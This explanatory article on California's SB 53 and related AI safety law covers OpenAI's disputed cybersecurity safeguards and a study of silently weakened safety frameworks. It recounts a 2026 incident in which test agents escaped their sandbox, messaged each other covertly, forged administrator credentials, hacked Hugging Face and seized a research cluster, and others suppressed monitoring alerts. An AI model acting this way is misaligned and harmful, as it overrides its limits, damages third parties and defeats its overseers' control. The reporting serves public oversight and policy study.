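New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. According to her announcement, the law carries maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The RAISE Act is also a low-penalty law, since $3 million is about forty minutes of revenue for a company of OpenAI's size.

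The act largely copies California's, though accounts differ on how much. City & State New York reported, and the San Francisco Public Press recounts, that Hochul sent legislators a draft during the negotiations that replaced their entire bill with language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53". The sponsors resisted and, according to the Public Press, kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public without California's threshold of 50 people.

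OpenAI pressed Hochul to align the New York bill with SB 53, as did a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This suggests that they expected SB 53 to cost them little, since companies do not usually lobby for a law that they expect to be expensive. They may have wanted only a single set of rules, but they could have asked for that without preferring the weaker set. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) later proposed a national framework based on the emerging consensus in state laws.

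Illinois followed with SB 315, which the Institute for Security and Technology groups with the California and New York laws as a model for that proposal. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Illinois framework as inspired by SB 53. The Illinois bill, which legislators passed unanimously in late May 2026, seems to go further than SB 53. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It* describes it as an audit mandate, which would restore the independent check that California's legislators gave up. Comparing the two states may still not separate the effect of audits from that of disclosure, because the same few companies have to comply in both and will probably write one document for both.

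## Whether developers keep to the safety commitments they write

SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety standard and then makes it illegal for the developer to break it. This can put pressure on a company that would barely notice a $1 million fine, because the accusation is easy to understand. Critics can compare the company's promise with its own account of what it did, without having to establish what a safe model is or what a careful developer would have done. If they find a mismatch, the company can hardly call its own standard unreasonable, and if it misleads the public about its compliance, it breaks the law a second time.

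A company that writes its own standard can easily avoid breaking it, either by wording its promises so loosely that almost any conduct satisfies them or by changing a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish a justification, so a developer that expects to miss its own standard can lower it before explaining why.

Both methods work best when few people read the policies closely. Zhu notes that The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs an AI Policy Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

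### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability, including cybersecurity. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and treated it as its first High model in this area. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but the company had no definitive evidence that it was High. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

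A High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against people who want to misuse the model and against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that its wording was ambiguous and that the misalignment safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

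| Point at issue | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's system card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When misalignment safeguards apply | High cybersecurity capability and "large-scale internal deployment" | High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Role of long-range autonomy | Part of the description of the risk | A condition for the safeguards |
| Evidence about autonomy | "Lack of autonomous capability" is a claim that a report on safeguards can make | Proxy tests, because OpenAI had no robust evaluation |
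| State of the safeguards | Must meet the "High standard" | Monitoring after the fact, which OpenAI considered inadequate for such a report |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The framework's cybersecurity table describes the risk in one column and the safeguards in another. Long-range autonomy appears only in the risk column, in a passage about models that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring. The safeguards column does not make it a condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

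There is still a case for OpenAI's reading. The framework calls its safeguards "guidelines" and tells staff to start from the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the misalignment risk in the cybersecurity row requires autonomy, a model without autonomy might not need safeguards against it. A separate passage requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating. That passage would add little for cybersecurity if a High rating alone already required these safeguards, though it would still matter for biology, where a High rating alone doesn't.

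The bigger problem for OpenAI is that its framework already provided for a report in which it could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. Staff compile this Safeguards Report before deploying a High model, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews it. OpenAI told Nolan that the group had confirmed that the model lacked autonomy, so part of the dispute may be about the form in which OpenAI made the argument.

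The evidence for the judgment was thin, however. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, by which it means the ability to run a severe attack without direction, and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which GPT-5.3-Codex was still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. These results make it hard to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though they don't prove that it had it.

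In the April 2025 revision of its framework, OpenAI had moved long-range autonomy from the main categories to a list of subjects for further research, because it considered the threat models too immature. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, welcomed the new research list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the change and argued that autonomy was emerging too quickly to leave off the main list. Ten months later, by OpenAI's reading, an important safeguard depended on a capability that the company could not measure well.

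The dispute also showed that developers have a third way to avoid breaking their own standards, by reinterpreting them. OpenAI left its framework unchanged and explained the intended meaning in a note in the system card. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification when it modifies its framework, but a company can argue that explaining existing words modifies nothing, so reinterpreting a framework may be even easier than revising it.

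OpenAI volunteered in its system card that its monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report and that its autonomy tests were weak. These disclosures gave the Midas Project more to quote when it accused the company, so other developers could wrongly conclude that they should disclose less.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since. It may have investigated privately, or decided the wording was too uncertain to sue over.

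### What became of the disputed passage

In the February system card, OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In March it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, another model with High cybersecurity safeguards, and applied the same reading despite the complaint. This time it cited proxy tests and some evidence from monitoring similar models in internal use, where it had seen them struggle to stay coherent and to keep pursuing a goal.

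In May, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties, which made it less clear whether the disputed promise was still enforceable. Nolan had described OpenAI's safety commitments in February as legally binding in California. In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. If that is correct, OpenAI may have removed the promise from SB 53's coverage without changing its wording, unless a court treats the older document as a framework under the act too.

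By then OpenAI's argument about autonomy no longer fitted its newest models. Two of them had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly operating independently for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI also disclosed in July that an internal model, built to work autonomously for very long periods, had behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI noticed the problem because it was monitoring the model, then paused access and strengthened the safeguards before restoring access.

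The Hugging Face breach raised a similar question about the framework's Critical level, which requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached that level. But one route to a Critical rating involves finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston told Nolan it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack met that test. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

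OpenAI changed its practice that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. It attributed the urgency to the Hugging Face breach, to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical, and to rapid progress in its research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which would cost far more than SB 53's maximum fine. The breach explains the change more easily than a complaint from six months earlier.

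OpenAI was slower to change the framework's text. The 2025 framework states that OpenAI expects to update it before any model reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra had reached that level. Yet Zhu's collection from that month contains no version of the framework later than 2025, so the disputed passage apparently still stood. OpenAI probably broke no promise, because it had written only that it "expected" to update the document. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its approach to internal deployment included alignment tests and close monitoring of models' behavior, which is roughly what the Midas Project had said was missing.

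### How much developers tell readers about their revisions

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex turned on a single passage. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied revisions more broadly by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment here is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered any of the following:

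- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who carries it out
- how strongly it binds, for example "may" in place of "will"
- how much the developer discloses
- the consequence of a test result.

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or a group of commitments that includes it, but omits the direction or substance. It is silent if the account doesn't identify it even that loosely. The silent revision rate has two versions:

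strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

where M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones. Microsoft's 2026 revision, for example, made 21 material changes, of which 3 were announced, 5 partially announced and 13 silent. Its strict rate is 18/21, or 86%, and its lenient rate is 13/21, or 62%.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. They contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict test and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The table lists them by date. Its last column leaves out commitments added in the later version.

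| Revision | Later version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakening or removing a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
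| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The four remaining revisions were all xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them, so they have no rate. Leaving them out makes the totals look better. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Half of those changes came in June 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but the law's duty to publish a justification covers only large frontier developers, and xAI may not have been one.

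Some of the silent changes were important. Anthropic had committed to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety procedures fell behind. In 2024 it replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving a clause that makes outside evaluation discretionary. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 without changing the version number, and the new text covered only models that exceed the frontier, no longer those that match it.

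Longer explanations did not clearly reduce the rate of silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy is more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent under the strict test. Google DeepMind described its 2026 revision in 358 words and had the lowest rate in the table. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic publishes redlines, copies that mark every edit, for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

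An announced change can be as bad as a silent one. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 retreated from its commitments to pause, and the Future of Life Institute still urged it to reverse the retreat. The public explanation made the change easier to criticize but did not prevent it.

### Whether the changes weaken safety

Among changes to existing commitments, 230 of 306, or 75%, weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, about 48% of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings, and leaving them out lowers the 75% to 70%. Developers were therefore adding commitments to their frameworks while loosening many existing ones. Whether the frameworks became weaker overall depends on how much each commitment matters, which these counts don't measure.

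Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, but notes that the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about what they have added. Under the lenient test the difference almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention the general area of a commitment about as often whether they weakened or strengthened it, but to be vaguer about what changed when they weakened it. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those contain only two or four strengthenings.

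The data offer little evidence that SB 53 made revisions more transparent. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, while the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. Across all twelve revisions, the share of weakenings fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and two gaps in the data make the comparison an even weaker test of SB 53. OpenAI, the only large frontier developer in the Institute for Law & AI's January count, has one traced revision, from 2025. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have rates for revisions both before and after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

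Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. Zhu also designed the rules, held the hypothesis being tested and settled disagreements. The models' codes agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether a developer had announced them. On that question, two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is a common minimum for even tentative conclusions.

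When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting each section of a framework as one unit, instead of each commitment, also lowers the rates, to 49% and 20%. No similar study exists of other industries' documents, so nobody knows whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their revisions.

### Revising for good reasons

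Developers can reply that a framework has to change as knowledge improves, and some weakenings are easy to defend. In June 2026, xAI dropped an honesty threshold that required only that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Zhu counts this as a weakening, but the threshold allowed so much dishonesty that it was hardly worth keeping. A law that forbade developers to weaken any commitment would also encourage them to promise very little.

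Better knowledge should sometimes show that a safeguard was too lax, but developers weakened existing commitments about three times as often as they strengthened them. The new commitments may reflect some of what developers learned. Competition and cost could explain the weakened commitments just as well as better knowledge could, and the texts alone don't show which explanation is right. This is a good reason to make developers justify their changes. But a developer can apparently satisfy SB 53 by explaining the general purpose of a revision without identifying each commitment it loosened. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, but a developer can also do this in general terms.

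Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their commitments and say whether it strengthens or weakens them, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would take little work, since developers already know what they edited, and they would still be free to revise their commitments. Zhu considers a redline sufficient, although it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones or say whether a commitment became stronger or weaker. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's changelog and version history did not disclose two of them under the strict test.

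Such a list would let journalists and groups like the Midas Project see at once which promises a company had loosened. It would also help plaintiffs, so some developers might respond by making fewer specific promises. The proposal still seems worthwhile, because the present rules already reward vagueness and let developers loosen commitments quietly. But it would not have resolved the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI changed no text. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Legislators could make that a duty by requiring developers to publish, before a release, an amendment to their framework that states any interpretation they rely on.

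## The Hugging Face incident and the lawsuits that followed

The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards against misaligned models. Five months later, several OpenAI models attacked another company. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But by mid-November, OpenAI faced a federal inquiry and two lawsuits under older laws, and its opponents were quoting its own publications against it.

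### A warning in May and an attack in July

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to measure their full ability. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the failure to May. The agents in this account are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own.

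- 12 May: during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these runs.
- 26 May: an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.
- 4 to 8 July: the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its hacking tests, but the leaders who handled the outage did not realize how the agents had been communicating. By 8 July agents were online again.
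- 11 and 12 July: agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and spread through its servers.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- 19 July: a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face.
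- 21 July: OpenAI told the public that its models were responsible.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Some of its tasks may have had no known solution, and agents that could not solve them tried riskier and riskier approaches instead of giving up. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

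### Why SB 53 required no report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis sets out four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
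- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The state said that the hack did not meet this threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is clearly right for three of the four categories. Nobody died or was injured. SB 53 associates unsupervised cyberattacks with catastrophic risk, but the damage was nowhere near the act's $1 billion threshold.

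The fourth category is harder to rule out because it does not require any harm. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and, by the company's own account, forged administrator credentials inside its systems, which looks like deception. The exception for tests may not apply, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into a target, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The state could reasonably argue that breaking through a technical barrier does not deceive the developer, or that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. But the wording leaves room for argument, and the answer also affects whistleblowers, because California's *Labor Code section 1107* uses nearly the same words to define the incidents that determine which employees count as safety staff.

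The third category would have fitted the hack best if legislators hadn't narrowed it. The Assembly committee's list of changes made to answer the bill's opponents includes limiting certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The list doesn't name the categories, but they are almost certainly the theft of weights and the loss of control, the two that now require death or injury. Legislators made the change between the committee's July 2025 analysis and the 5 September version of the bill. Without the requirement of death or injury, "loss of control of a frontier model" would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and perhaps the unauthorized internet access in May as well. This amendment has already mattered more than the cut in the maximum fine.

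Wiener, who wrote both California bills, said that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one. A smaller change to the law would have been enough for this incident. New York requires developers to report an incident that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press. A spokesman for the New York bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The July attack would very likely have qualified.

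A mandatory report would not have informed the public, though. CalMatters (2025) noted that people cannot obtain SB 53's incident reports through records requests, and that even legislators and the governor may receive them with trade secrets removed. A wider definition would have helped most if it had made OpenAI tell the state in June that agents were escaping their restrictions. But the 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not understand what its staff had seen.

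### What the companies disclosed anyway

OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the attack a day after finding that they were involved. If SB 53 had applied, the company would have had until 4 August to report the incident and could have given much less detail. The law requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI (2026) described the test, named one of the models involved and admitted that it had left some safeguards off on purpose.

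This is some evidence that a company will disclose a serious failure without a legal duty, but OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it. On 24 July Fortune reported that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions at a round table the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face's chief executive called on OpenAI to release the details of the hack and fund $100 million of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

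OpenAI added seven points to its statement on 28 July. Fortune read them alongside a 23-page report that Hugging Face had just published. One point was that agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four other services. The full technical report followed on 26 August, along with an independent one by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treated neither report as final and listed what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

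*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and that those did not trigger SB 53 either. Meta's model had hacked an outside system, which Meta attributed to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an article on a member of Congress's website. One company's admission may have made it easier for the others to come forward, or riskier for them to stay silent.

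Voluntary disclosure probably works best for incidents like these, in which an outside victim may report the incident first. It is less reliable when nobody outside the company knows what happened. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to state investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of them. The undisclosed incidents may have been less serious, which would be a decent reason for leaving them out, but outsiders could not check.

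### The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to Sam Altman. California's attorney general did not sign. They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and any staff complaints or recommendations about safeguards for testing, and warned that a court could punish the company for failing to do so (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that the tests were under control.

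They relied on Hugging Face's technical report, press coverage and OpenAI's statement of 21 July, so they did not need an SB 53 report. They used OpenAI's description of its tests in their request that the company stop testing. They wrote that "facts already in the public record" suggested possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter could not force OpenAI to stop, but its request to preserve records mattered immediately, because a warning that an engineer had emailed to a manager in June might now end up in court.

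The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October (first reported by Curi, 2026, in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). According to an Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make executives testify. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

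The request for marketing materials is the most relevant here because a regulator investigating deception needs to know what a company told people as well as what it did. With both sets of documents, the FTC can look for mismatches between a developer's framework and its conduct, the kind SB 53 makes illegal, and can also examine promises that are not in any framework. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

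### OpenAI's request to extend SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the act. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defined narrowly as behavior that might get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from circumventing a company's internal controls.

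The request can be read as a response to what happened in July. OpenAI had just learned that a model could do serious damage before release, a risk that SB 53 hardly addresses outside its provisions on internal use. In its August account, OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. OpenAI may have been sincere, since the rule it asked for would have exposed its own failure.

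OpenAI may plausibly also have acted out of self-interest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the request might help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb the cost of such safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it required monitoring for all tool-using training runs and tests of its most capable models. Three days later, it asked California to require all developers to do such monitoring. The new rule would therefore have added little to what OpenAI had already decided to spend, but it might have cost a smaller rival a great deal.

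Both motives could easily be real, and the second does not make the proposal a bad one. An expensive safeguard is easier to keep if competitors have to pay for it too. The wording is a better guide to the proposal's value than the motive. OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster would not have qualified by itself, because the cluster did not belong to a third party, and the definition probably would not have covered agents leaving each other messages in May. Legislators who want early warnings would need a broader definition, closer to New York's.

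### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also cites the civil code's provision on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53.

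The complaint's main allegations are that OpenAI:

- misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight
- "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped the test environment
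- admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing
- answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The allegation about missed signs has the most support, because OpenAI itself wrote that a team had seen disallowed internet access in late May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. It is much harder to prove that OpenAI *knowingly* put the public at risk, because failing to get a warning to the right people is bad management rather than a decision to carry on despite it.

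Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, which conflicts with OpenAI's published account. In that account, from August, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. If OpenAI's version is correct, its monitoring did work, but only eight days after the first break-in, when Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion publicly.

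#### The documents behind the complaint

Bonta cites several statements that OpenAI or its staff had published. The complaint's introduction quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two more. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published a research report that found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

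SB 53 does not appear to have required any of these, since developers do not have to publish research on monitoring, statements by employees or a count of incidents. The assurances about strict oversight are less clear. OpenAI could have made them in a framework or a system card, which SB 53 now requires or accepts, but the introduction does not tie them to a particular document or name the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. If the case reaches trial and the assurances came from OpenAI's compliance framework, it would be the first good example of SB 53 supplying evidence for a claim under another law. For now, the suit mostly shows the value of documents that OpenAI published by choice.

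The state's investigation produced the figure of more than 80 incidents. Since January, SB 53 had required OpenAI to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Yet Bonta writes that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency". The summaries seem not to have fully informed his office, perhaps because they omitted these incidents or because the emergency office never passed the summaries on. The state's lawyers appear to have learned more from the investigation, even though OpenAI allegedly obstructed it, than from eight months of confidential reporting.

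#### What OpenAI could lose

The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law looks even smaller than SB 53's. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so a violation by both would cost $5,000. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

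But the total depends on what counts as a violation. California courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them. If a court did this and found that OpenAI had misled a hypothetical one million people, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges have discretion over the amount and would probably set it lower, but the possibility gives the state bargaining power it would not have under SB 53.

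Bonta also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance. The orders could easily matter most to OpenAI, because a judge could in principle require particular safeguards for testing and punish the company for ignoring them. SB 53 sets a fine for violations but does not say how a developer must test its models, so a suit under that act alone would probably have produced much less.

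This may be why Bonta relied on older laws. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework, so it might not cover a general assurance about sandboxes. The Unfair Competition Law bans deceptive practices whatever their subject, and the nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement. Bonta may also not have wanted to be the first to test a new statute in a case this prominent.

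OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had incidents too, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's oversight differed from what the company had said about it.

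### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a broader case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. It seeks an injunction but no money.

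In their introduction, the plaintiffs allege that the developers are building systems they cannot control and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite press reports that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also cite reports that the companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events.

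Much of the rest comes from the defendants' own statements. The plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go very badly. They also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements help show that the companies foresaw the danger. They are weaker evidence of deception, because a company that warns people about a risk has not hidden it.

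The most revealing source is Anthropic's registration statement for its public share offering. In an amendment dated 10 November, two days before the suit, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Federal securities law, rather than AI law, required Anthropic to describe such risks. The penalties under that law are severe, since a misleading omission can expose a company to claims from everyone who bought its shares. The opening of the plaintiffs' complaint relies on the frank admission in the prospectus, though they may also have found useful passages in the developers' safety frameworks.

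The opening allegations do not use SB 53 as the unlawful act. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, and the plaintiffs' statement that AI systems are "already autonomously breaking the law" refers, in context, to hacking and similar conduct by the agents. A claim based on SB 53 would have needed a particular promise that a particular company broke, such as the disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could not have supported a case against all five companies at once.

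The suit faces some obstacles that Bonta's does not. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult for advocacy groups. They are also asking a judge to decide how five companies should develop AI, which legislatures have mostly avoided doing, and a court might prefer to wait for lawmakers. Even a suit that fails can force companies to produce documents if it reaches discovery.

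### How a safety promise becomes evidence

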